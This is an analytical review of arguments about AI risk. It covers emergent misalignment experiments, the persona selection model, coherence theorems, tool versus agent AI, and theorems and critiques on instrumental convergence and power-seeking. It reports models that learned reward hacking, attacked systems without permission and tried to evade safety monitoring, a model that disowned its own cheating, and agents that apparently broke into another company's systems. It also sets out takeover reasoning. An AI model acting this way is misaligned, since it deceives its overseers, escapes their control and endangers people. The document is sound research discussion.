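The comparison is weak mainly because evolution has so little direct control over what a person comes to value. It selects DNA, which shapes the brain only indirectly, and the brain then learns for decades from experiences on which evolution gives no feedback. Training adjusts a model's weights directly, and developers can reward individual answers or supply examples of the conduct they want. A child's upbringing may be a closer parallel than the history of the species. Developers can also look ahead, whereas natural selection could not anticipate contraception and adjust human desires in advance. Hubinger and colleagues also noted the difference between DNA and weights. They thought that having to fit a brain's design into DNA might favour compact, general-purpose search, so the absence of that constraint in machine learning is a reason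 to expect fewer mesa-optimisers.

Shapira replied with a thought experiment about an observer of the Earth a million years ago. The observer sees that fish have been shaped for swimming and beavers for building dams, and concludes that no species will ever go to the moon, since there is no air in space. Pope answered that he would not have made that mistake. The example is about abilities that go far beyond the conditions that produced them, so it supports the half of the "sharp left turn" that concerns abilities but doesn't show what happens to goals.

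CoinRun is a better reply, because the training procedure adjusted the agent's weights directly and the agent still learned the wrong goal. Evolution shows that a process can select for one thing and produce a mind that wants another. It doesn't show how often machine learning will do the same, because the two processes differ in ways that would affect the frequency.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

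In CoinRun the unintended goal was closely related to the reward. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a much stranger kind of generalisation, which they called emergent misalignment. They further trained language models on examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also behaved badly when asked ordinary questions unrelated to programming. Some said they wanted to harm people or take over the world. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and one of the Qwen models.

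Two comparisons helped narrow down the cause. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the examples presented as educational. The effect therefore depended on insecure code being given to someone who had not asked for it.

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that something similar could follow from cheating in training. They told models about ways to cheat on programming tasks, through instructions or invented documents, and then rewarded them on tasks where the cheats worked. Models that learned to cheat also behaved badly in tests unrelated to programming.

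In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four openly available models. When the instructions described the cheats, all four learned to use them under most settings, even though the instructions also told them not to. When the descriptions came from documents, only the two Olmo models learned to cheat.

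The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. In the runs with documents, the Olmo models' overall rate of misaligned behaviour ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. Most of the increase came from one test, Frame Colleague, on which two runs of the smaller Olmo model scored 65% and 39% despite differing only in their random starting conditions. The increase for that model was also hard to interpret, because a comparison run with no opportunity to cheat became slightly more misaligned too. The documents alone made two of the models behave worse before any training by reward, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had not found in their own experiments. Learning to cheat can evidently spread to other behaviour, but the extent depends on the model and partly on chance.

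### The persona account

The connection between insecure code and taking over the world is easier to see if one asks what kind of person would write such code, and hard to see if one thinks of a trained model as an optimiser with a goal. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) take the first approach in *The Persona Selection Model*, developing an idea that several earlier writers had proposed. While learning to predict human writing, a model learns to simulate many characters, both real and fictional. Later training refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to.

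On this account, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. If h is a possible character, x the request and y the response in the example, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of that character:

P(h | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, h) × P(h)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Assistant starts with a 99% chance of being decent and a 1% chance of being malicious. A decent character would put a security hole in a stranger's program 1% of the time, and a malicious one 50% of the time. After one such example, the chance that the Assistant is malicious is about 34%, and after two it is about 96%. If the user has asked for insecure code, both characters are about equally likely to supply it, so the example doesn't change the odds. Consistent with this, models trained on the same code no longer become broadly misaligned when developers add such a request to the training examples.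 Marks and colleagues think training probably doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly.

This account predicts a different kind of failure. Bostrom and Yudkowsky warned about an alien optimiser whose goal had nothing to do with human motives. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to come from traits that people would recognise, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. Some of the remedies are different too. For example, developers might add stories about admirable AIs to the training text. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding more descriptions of badly behaved AI made the finished model behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better.

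The early literature is part of that training text. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, the model continued that the goal was to make paperclips. Marks and colleagues consider it extremely implausible that any part of its training rewarded such a goal. They think the model picked a typical secret goal for an AI from stories in its training text.

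They are less certain that the character explains everything. In one extreme view, which they call the "shoggoth" after a fictional monster, the underlying network has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. One of their experiments fits poorly with the second view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user was about to toss a coin to choose between a task the model liked and one it disliked. The model only had to continue the user's words, so the Assistant was not speaking. In one version, it gave the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. The model it was trained from typically gave each result about half the time.

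Networks can also learn to pursue goals without any human characters to draw on, as programs that taught themselves Go have shown. Marks and colleagues therefore think much more training by reward could make the persona account less accurate, although they saw no sign of this during 2025.

### Tests of the persona account in 2026

Some of the best evidence for the account comes from looking inside the networks. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) examined "features", patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, in four openly available models. Harmful training strengthened features connected with deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened ones connected with safety and with being an assistant. Artificially strengthening individual features in a well-behaved model produced misaligned answers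 up to 62% of the time, and adjusting them in a misaligned model returned its behaviour almost to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found many stories about villains and domination. Subject matter alone was not enough to cause misalignment; the structure of a response and phrasing typical of AI-written text were also important.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how far a bad character spreads. They trained five models to give unsafe advice in one field, such as medicine, and tested them in others, such as home repairs. They also trained models to be sycophantic. If p is the rate of the behaviour in the trained field and q the rate in another field, the two are related approximately by:

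Φ⁻¹(q) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. With invented values of −0.5 for α and 0.6 for β, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe home-repair advice about 31% of the time. If the medical rate rose to 84%, the home-repair rate would rise to about 54%.

For a given pair of fields, different models fell roughly on the same line. In the median case, a line fitted to the other models explained about 94% of the variation in a model's behaviour for sycophancy and 67% for unsafe advice. Unsafe advice spread less when the researchers trained only the last few layers of the network, which is hard to explain if all that matters is what an example implies about the Assistant's character. Sycophancy behaved more like a character trait, appearing in new fields about as often as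 in the trained one, whichever layers the researchers changed.

Other work questions whether the new character is coherent. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the account does not predict whether harmful training will produce one consistent character, or whether that character will explain all of the model's behaviour. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the training also damages the model's general ability to keep characters distinct. On that view, some of the misbehaviour comes from a damaged simulator, which better role models for the Assistant would not repair.

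The hardest case to explain with a simple version of the account comes from Anthropic. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large model on 80 of the company's training tasks that they knew it could cheat on. In simulations, the model attacked systems it had no permission to access and tried to get around safety monitoring in order to score well. It appeared aligned when there was no clear grader and no reward for misbehaving. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sought reward beyond the current task.

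Unlike a paperclip maximiser, this model did not pursue its goal everywhere and for as long as it could. It apparently also failed to meet the first condition for deceptive alignment. It misbehaved only when there was a score to win, whereas emergent misalignment had suggested a model that would misbehave generally. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes a milder version of this behaviour in ordinary use, where models try to look successful and make little effort on tasks that are hard to check.

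The persona account can explain both a villain and a narrow reward-seeker after the fact, but developers cannot yet use it to predict which one their training will produce. For example, a defender of the account could say, perhaps rightly, that the Anthropic model had become a character obsessed with getting high scores.

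## Coherence and goal-directed behaviour

A system with a wrong goal is far more dangerous if it pursues that goal in every situation than if it does so only when there is a score to win. Bostrom and Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to be the more dangerous kind, an expected-utility maximiser that judges every choice by one consistent measure. Humans don't behave this way, so the prediction needed an argument.

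In 2007, Omohundro used decision theory to argue that an agent whose choices do not maximise expected utility will lose resources and get nothing in return. The following year he argued that intelligent machines would want to avoid such losses, and would therefore turn their goals into a utility function and maximise it.

### The money pump

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay one coin to exchange anything it has for something it prefers. It starts with A. It pays a trader one coin to exchange A for C, a second to exchange C for B, and a third to exchange B for A. It now has A again and is three coins poorer. The trader can repeat the cycle until the agent runs out of coins.

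No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to satisfy:

U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A)

Omohundro's example was a person who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and so wastes a lot of time in taxis. Yudkowsky used pizza toppings in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). His customer pays a penny for one swap, makes the other two for free, and ends up with the original slice and a penny less. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy would have done strictly better. Any consistent ranking of the toppings avoids the loss, so the argument doesn't favour one topping over another.

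The same reasoning extends from rankings to quantities. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible. A liver transplant costs $1,000,000 and saves one child, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three people. If he pays for the transplant and turns down the machine, he saves two fewer people and spends $900,000 more than if he had done the reverse. To avoid all such mistakes, he must choose as if he had set a single price on a life, whether or not he has one in mind. This holds at least where each option's cost is small compared with his budget.

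The argument for using probabilities relies on bets. Someone who thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar on heads, and 70 cents for one worth a dollar on tails. Together the tickets cost $1.30 and always pay exactly a dollar, so the buyer loses 30 cents however the coin lands. Avoiding a certain loss here requires probabilities that add up to one.

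Yudkowsky conceded that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation. He thought this might make little difference to human observers, who would be unable to spot the remaining mistakes of a machine much more intelligent than themselves. The machine would look to them like an expected-utility maximiser, and they might as well treat it as one.

### The twitching robot

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that this conclusion says almost nothing about behaviour. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), he showed that every agent maximises some utility function. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a an action the agent might take next. Then define:

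U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would in fact take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The agent gets the highest possible score at every step, whatever it does. Shah's example is a robot that constantly twitches. It maximises this function, and nobody can exploit it, but it isn't trying to achieve anything. The agent with circular preferences can escape criticism in the same way. If the history it likes best is one where it trades in circles until its coins run out, it has lost nothing it values.

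The theorems rule out more behaviour when utility depends on the state of the world at a given time, such as the number of coins the agent holds. But Shah saw no reason to assume that an AI's utility function takes that form. He also pointed out that Omohundro's 2008 paper defined an artificial intelligence as a system that tries to accomplish goals. Omohundro therefore assumed goals from the start, and the mathematics described only how an agent with goals should pursue them.

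Shah argued that a twitching robot could still be intelligent, since it might contain machinery that predicts the future accurately but has no effect on its movements. He agreed that nobody would build such a robot, but said that this is a fact about builders, so an argument for dangerous AI has to include some claim about what people will build or what training will produce.

Defenders of the coherence argument have since argued that training should remove a system's circular preferences, along with any preference for histories in which it goes in circles. Reward in training usually depends on results, and a system that goes in circles gets worse results than one that doesn't. This is plausible for most tasks that developers reward, but it concedes Shah's point, because the prediction now depends on how developers train their systems.

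Katja Grace thought Shah had overcorrected. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), she argued that an agent that can change itself has some reason to become more coherent, even if the theorems don't rule out any behaviour. But the strength of that pressure is an empirical matter, and the pressure need not lead to a sensible utility function. In her later list of counterarguments, Grace described an agent that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it treats oranges inconsistently and decides to value them the same as pears, but its preferences are still circular. She guessed that such failed repairs are less common than successful ones, but did not know.

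### Preferences with gaps

Writers on AI risk often cited "coherence theorems" as proof that an agent must maximise expected utility or else risk following a dominated strategy. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley, then a philosopher at Oxford, went through the theorems they cited and found that none of them proves this.

The best known is the theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are outcomes with probabilities attached, and shows that an agent's choices fit expected-utility maximisation exactly when its preferences satisfy four conditions:

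- *Completeness.* Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity.* If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence.* If it prefers X to Y, it still prefers X when both come mixed with the same chance of some third lottery.
- *Continuity.* If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture is worse.

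The theorem doesn't mention exploitation or dominated strategies. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

Thornley argues that an agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. This would violate completeness, which can seem harmless because an agent faced with two options has to do something. For example, someone might be unable to choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If the dollar makes no difference, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and no utility function can represent her preferences.

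She also seems vulnerable to a money pump. She starts with the egg and a dollar, trades them for the album, and then trades the album for the egg alone. Neither trade goes against her preferences, but she has lost a dollar. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, she would then refuse the egg alone and keep the album. The policy never requires her to act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows in advance what trades are coming, and she can predict her own later choices.

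Shah responded in the comments with a short proof that an agent immune to money pumps cannot have circular preferences. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that avoiding circular preferences is a much weaker condition than maximising expected utility. They continued to disagree about whether earlier writers had made an error or merely left an assumption unstated. They agreed that a case for AI risk needs a separate reason to expect goal-directed systems, and Shah thought there were plausible ones. Adam Bales has also criticised the coherence argument. Bales and colleagues write in their review that the connection between avoiding manipulation and maximising expected utility is less straightforward than simple versions of the argument assume.

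Thornley's result removes a proof but doesn't make the feared behaviour much less likely. An agent might have a preferential gap between paperclips and staples and still prefer more paperclips to fewer without limit. Its preferences would be incomplete, but people in its way would be no safer. Money pumps are also a limited threat in practice, because an agent with circular preferences loses nothing until somebody offers it the right series of trades.

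### Tools, services and agents

If the mathematics does not imply that intelligent systems must have goals, developers might choose to build systems without them. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012). His example was Google Maps, which plans and displays a route but leaves the driver to decide whether to follow it. A "tool AI" could be far better than people at planning and still only answer questions.

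Yudkowsky answered that somebody would still have to define what makes a plan good. This is easy for a route, where the user mostly wants the shortest journey, and very hard for a plan to cure a disease or run an economy. Human approval is a safeguard only if people can understand what they are approving. If they carry out a plan they cannot understand because the tool recommends it, the result is much the same as if the tool had acted by itself.

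Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, developed a broader alternative in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected advanced AI to consist of many specialised services, each doing a bounded task such as translating text, designing machines or helping to develop new services. Together they could do anything a superintelligence could, including speeding up AI research, but no single system would have long-term goals of its own.

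The usual reply to both proposals is that agents have a commercial advantage. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that a system that waits for a person to approve every step will lose to one that acts at once. He also thought agents would become more capable, because they can choose which calculations to run and which information to collect. According to Bales and colleagues, Carlsmith argues that systems with goals are well suited to complex tasks, and that training on such tasks might produce systems that pursue goals even if developers did not intend it.

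Grace replied that there are also economic reasons to avoid agents that are hard to control. Employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. If a maximiser causes trouble whenever its owner describes the goal slightly wrongly, customers will want something less single-minded. She calls such systems "pseudo-agents" because they push towards an outcome in many situations without taking every opportunity to bring it about. One could build a house-cleaning robot entirely out of rules such as "if you are in the hallway, move north". It would tidy the house reliably without any internal pressure to become more coherent.

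Events have largely supported the claim that people would want agents. The first widely used chatbots were close to Karnofsky's tools, since they produced text and left the user to act on it. In 2023 programmers connected them to the internet in projects such as Auto-GPT, which tried to pursue a goal through a series of steps. In 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which used a web browser on its user's behalf, and both OpenAI and Anthropic released agents that write, run and correct code. By 2026 such agents were ordinary commercial products, and few developers had held back because they thought tools would be safer.

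These products are still a long way from the maximiser of the early texts. A coding agent works on the task its user gives it, often asks for permission, and stops when it has finished. Companies run many copies of one model on separate tasks, rather like Drexler's services, except that a single general model provides most of them. Customers have favoured agents that persist at a task, and there is little sign that they want agents with goals beyond it.

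However, AI agents given a limited task may still act far outside it. In July 2026 OpenAI found that a large group of its agents had probably broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while doing a limited job in an evaluation of their hacking skills.

### Measuring coherence in language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models have consistent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes and asked models again and again which of two they preferred. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), chosen to fit the answers as well as possible with the formula:

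P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

Φ converts a position on the bell curve into a probability. For example, if x's average utility is one point higher than y's and both have a standard deviation of 0.5, the model should choose x about 92% of the time.

Larger models fitted this formula better. In the largest, preferences were circular, as in the money pump, for fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes. Coin tosses would produce circular preferences a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns are circular. The larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average value of its outcomes, as expected-utility theory requires. Some of the preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that lives in some countries were worth several times as much as lives in others.

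The study is good evidence that models' preferences become more orderly as the models grow, even though nobody programmed them to, but it is weaker evidence about goals. A model that has learned which things people generally consider better will rank outcomes consistently whether or not it would do anything to bring them about. The method also forces a choice between two options, so it cannot distinguish indifference from one of Thornley's preferential gaps. To distinguish them, the researchers would have had to improve one option slightly and see whether the answer changed.

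*The Hot Mess of AI*, by Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), looked at failures instead of stated preferences. They wanted to know whether capable models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They gave a model the same task many times and divided its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. If the right answer is 10, a model that always says 12 has a squared error of 4, all of it from bias, so its incoherence is 0%. A model that says 8 half the time and 12 the other half also has a squared error of 4, but its average is correct, so its incoherence is 100%.

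Hägele and colleagues applied this measure to science questions, programming tasks and tests of safety-related behaviour. The longer models spent reasoning or acting, the more incoherent their failures became. Larger models tended to be more coherent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but were often equally or less coherent on hard ones. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a procedure for minimising a mathematical function. As these networks grew, they learned what to aim for faster than they learned to pursue it reliably. Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

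That conclusion depends partly on measuring incoherence as variance's share of total error. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 3, while a large model has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 1. Incoherence rises from 25% to 50%, although the large model is both more accurate and more consistent. Most of the tasks also had a known right answer that the model was presumably trying to give, so its mistakes reveal little about how it would act if it had a different goal. If a system sought power by a different route each time, its behaviour might vary widely while its goal stayed the same.

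The two studies are compatible, because a model can rank outcomes consistently when comparing them in pairs and still behave inconsistently during a long task. Neither study found a maximiser of the kind the early texts described. Mazeika and colleagues found some of the orderly preferences such a system would need, but Hägele and colleagues found that today's models don't yet act as steadily as it would.

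### A weaker assumption

Many later authors no longer assume a perfect maximiser. In his 2022 report on power-seeking AI, for example, Carlsmith asks only whether systems will use a model of how the world works to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. A system can do this, as people do, with gaps in its preferences, occasional contradictions and no explicit utility function.

Commercial pressure supports this assumption better than it supports the older one. If an agent has a 1% chance at each step of losing track of what it is doing, and cannot recover, it will finish about 37% of tasks that take 100 steps (0.99^100) but only about one in 23,000 that take 1,000. To sell agents for longer work, developers have to make them less likely to lose track, or better at noticing and correcting their mistakes. This gives developers a strong reason, independent of the theorems, to train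 systems that keep to an aim despite obstacles.

The weaker assumption also supports a weaker conclusion. A perfect maximiser of an open-ended goal would take every worthwhile opportunity to advance it, however small the gain. Grace instead imagines an AI that behaves like a good executive trying to make Walmart profitable. It plans and forecasts, but it doesn't invent nanotechnology to control customers' brains. Whether such a system is dangerous depends on how far it will go to achieve its goal and what it will do when people get in its way, which researchers have to measure.

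## Instrumental convergence and the pursuit of power

The early authors expected even a machine with a harmless-sounding goal to resist people who got in its way, because things such as survival and resources help with almost any goal. Omohundro called the resulting tendencies "drives" in 2008. Bostrom thought the word was misleading because it suggests an urge like hunger. Most people have no drive to file a tax return, but they file one because the consequences of not filing would interfere with nearly everything else they want.

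### Five goals that help with other goals

Bostrom named five instrumental goals that he expected many intelligent agents to pursue in a wide range of situations, and he noted exceptions to most of them.

- *Self-preservation.* An agent that still exists next year can go on working towards its goal. Software that can copy itself may care little about any one copy.
- *Goal-content integrity.* An agent is more likely to achieve its present goal if it keeps that goal. It might still change its goals to win trust, for example by coming to value its promises for their own sake and letting its partners check that it does.
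- *Cognitive enhancement.* Better reasoning leads to better decisions, but it has costs. The larva of the sea squirt swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for good, and then digests part of its own brain.
- *Technological perfection.* Better technology turns the same materials into more of what the agent wants, if the gain is worth the cost of developing it.
- *Resource acquisition.* Matter and energy can serve almost any purpose. An agent with poor technology or strong rivals may find that getting more of them isn't worth the effort.

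An agent with a modest goal may still want more resources. Bostrom imagined an expected-utility maximiser that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could recount them and build better instruments to check again, because each check slightly raises the probability that there really are 32. It would stop only if it had something better to do. The example depends on the agent being a perfect maximiser, since an agent satisfied with being 99% sure would make its paperclips and stop.

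Instrumental convergence and the orthogonality thesis together explain how a machine could be dangerous without malice. A superintelligence that cared only about calculating the digits of pi would have reasons to gather computers and energy without limit, and to get rid of anyone who might switch it off. Bostrom added that it might cooperate with people while this produced more digits, but would stop as soon as it expected to calculate more by destroying humanity.

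### A theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) gave part of this argument a mathematical form. A small example shows the main idea. An agent can shut down, which leads to one end state, or continue, which lets it choose among three others. It then stays in the end state it reaches. Nobody knows what the agent values, so we can treat the rewards for the four end states as independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Each state is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so continuing is optimal with probability 3/4. With n end states available by continuing, the probability is n/(n + 1), or 99% when n is 99.

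Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Let V*(s) be the most reward an agent can collect from state s onwards, R(s) the reward for s itself, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the agent values later rewards. Then:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

E stands for the average over all the rewards the agent might have. If each reward in the example is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the state with three options ahead of it has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. The shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw.

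The theorem holds even if the rewards are not independent. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four end states in 24 orders. The highest reward is available after "continue" in 18 of them and after shutdown in 6. Turner and colleagues proved a general version for any environment where the futures that follow one action include a copy of the futures that follow another, as long as no third action leads to the same states. Whatever one believes about the agent's rewards, at least as many rearrangements of those beliefs favour the action with more options as favour the other.

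The proof assumes a finite number of possible states, rewards that depend only on which states the agent visits, and an optimal agent, meaning one that earns the most reward possible. "Most" refers to rearrangements of rewards, so the theorem is a counting argument and doesn't explain how training gives a system its goals. It also supports only part of the fear about power-seeking. Turner and colleagues proved that optimal agents tend, in this sense, to avoid shutdown, but only conjectured that such agents would gather resources at other agents' expense.

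In a 2022 follow-up, Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli acknowledged that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal, and extended the theorem to some other ways of making decisions. Turner has since objected to treating the original theorem as evidence about trained networks. In his view, reward shapes a network's habits during training but does not generally become what the network tries to maximise.

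### Thorstad's three claims

The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that writers on AI risk often defend a weak claim about convergence and then rely on a much stronger one. He separates three:

1. Power would help with many different goals.
2. Many intelligent agents would pursue power.
3. Many intelligent agents would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

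It is harder to establish that an agent will pursue power than that power is useful, because an agent can have several goals and may not sacrifice all the others to one. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. It is harder still to establish that the pursuit of power would lead to catastrophe, because that depends on how much power agents would pursue and how much they would harm others to get it. Most people want to be paid, but few would commit robbery for money, and almost nobody wants to rule the world.

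Defenders usually try to close the gap by arguing that AI systems will be misaligned. Thorstad replies that a system that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but would hardly threaten humanity. To be a threat, a system would have to care far too little about people losing control, or value something else so much that it would accept that loss. He accepts that reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation happen, but says that no known example of misgeneralisation comes close to that degree of error. Many of the examples also involve very simple systems.

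He expects language models to do better because they understand morality and instructions. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence of how a model would act, because a model can easily condemn an imaginary plan. OpenAI's o3 disowned its cheating when METR asked about it, even though it had cheated.

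Thorstad's objections to the theorem are stronger. One is that power in Turner's sense is no threat in itself, since an agent that wants to save whales or help people also benefits from keeping its options open. Another is that the result depends on how one describes shutting down. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If the small example had nine such states instead of one shutdown state, the best state would lie in Dreamland in 9 cases out of 12, and by the same reasoning agents would usually choose to go there. A defender could answer that a clever agent would see that the nine states are much alike and value them about equally, but then the number of states would no longer predict the agent's choice.

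Thorstad also questions why rearranged rewards should matter. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives the values of a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more rearrangements that favour crime. This doesn't make him any more likely to have become a criminal, because he didn't acquire his values at random. Critics of other counting arguments have pointed out that training doesn't assign values at random either. But this doesn't show which values training does produce, and Thorstad would need separate evidence to justify his confidence that a superintelligence would learn good ones.

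### Choices under random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow grants the early authors the assumption that Thorstad rejects. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks what she would probably do. He also distinguishes what would be useful to have from what it makes sense to pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with his goals, but he will not try to become one because it would take a long time and he would probably fail. If Sia's only goal is to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to build advanced technology would only delay her.

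Gallow first considers single decisions. If Sia has two options, random desires are equally likely to favour either, whatever the options are. The three-in-four result is different because it applies to an agent who has more control after the decision. Suppose that "continue" sends Sia to one of three end states at random. Its value to her is the average of the three, which is as likely to be below the value of shutting down as above it. If she can choose among the three after continuing, she gets the best of them, and the chance that she prefers to continue is again three in four.

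With three or more options, a bias appears towards those that leave less to chance. For normally distributed desires, the uncertainty about how much Sia will value an action is proportional to:

‖P‖ = √(Σ P(w)²)

P(w) is the probability that the action leads to outcome w. The formula gives 1 for an action with a certain outcome, about 0.71 for one with two equally likely outcomes, and about 0.58 for one with three. An average of several random values tends to fall near the middle, so an action with an uncertain outcome is less likely to be either the best or the worst on the list. Gallow points out that keeping a novel and disruptive agent alive may leave more to chance than ending its life.

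Gallow finds that sequences of decisions involve biases towards keeping one's present desires and towards actions that allow more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, developing technology or acquiring resources. The bias towards more choices favours plans for gaining power, but these plans also tend to be less predictable, which counts against them. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow said he had "no idea" which effect would be larger in a given case.

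Other philosophers have attacked single items on Bostrom's list. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler argue that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so the agent is not failing to pursue any of its goals. The objection shows that such an agent need not be irrational, but an agent that wants paperclips and compares plans by their predicted results would still see that abandoning this goal leads to fewer paperclips. Bales and colleagues describe an argument by Peter Salib that an AI might avoid improving itself because it would face its own version of the alignment problem and could fail to control its improved successor's goals. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin objects that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote"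 a goal, and examines whether the existing accounts can support it.

Bales and colleagues reply to Gallow that nobody will build an AI with randomly chosen desires, so the argument should be about whether power helps with the goals that real systems will have. Human intentions, training materials and technical limits will shape those goals. This objection weakens Gallow's reassuring results as well as the alarming general ones. A company that trains a system to increase its profits over several years is choosing a goal for which money and influence are unusually useful, but they are of little use for translating a page of text.

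*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* argues that there is some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but that one often cannot tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. The claim is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents that have a good chance of gaining almost complete power, since such power would help with nearly any goal.

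### Motive and opportunity

In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith concedes that his earlier work left instrumental convergence too vague. He writes that an AI's options and motives as a whole have to favour seeking power, and that having some reason to seek it is not enough. He lists what would have to be true of an AI that "goes rogue", meaning that it seeks power in ways its makers did not intend.

Some of the listed conditions concern the AI's abilities. It has to make plans, act on them consistently, and consider plans that involve going rogue. It must also care about results in the world, over a period long enough to gain power and then use it. An agent with ten minutes to finish a programming task may not have time to profit from stolen computers. Carlsmith thinks developers are on course to build systems that meet these conditions or something close to them, because customers want agents that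 can run a company or manage a pension. He sees no strong commercial case for agents that plan over unlimited periods.

The remaining condition is that going rogue has to look better to the AI than its best alternative. Carlsmith compares this with an employee who is thinking of stealing $10 million from her company, with an even chance of success. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money, given that she would have to live in hiding, and on how much she minds lying and stealing. It also depends on how bad getting caught would be and how content she is with her job. He doesn't give a formula, but a simple version would be that she steals if:

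p × A − I − (1 − p) × F > S

Here p is the chance of success, A the value of success to her, I her reluctance to do what it takes, F the cost of failure, and S the value of carrying on as normal. Suppose A is 10, I is 2, F is 8 and S is 3. With an even chance of success, the left side is −1 and she stays honest, but with a 99% chance it is 7.8 and she steals.

Now suppose success is worth only 4 to her. Even with a 99% chance of success, she stays honest, because the left side is about 1.9. But if she could find a way to get the money that didn't offend her scruples, the term I would fall to zero, the left side would rise to about 3.9, and she would steal. Carlsmith thinks the early literature reached its conclusion so easily because the AI it described was in that position. A superintelligence that could take over the world easily, and in many different ways, would have little reason to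 fear failure and could probably find a route that avoided its inhibitions, so even a slight preference for having control would be enough to motivate a takeover.

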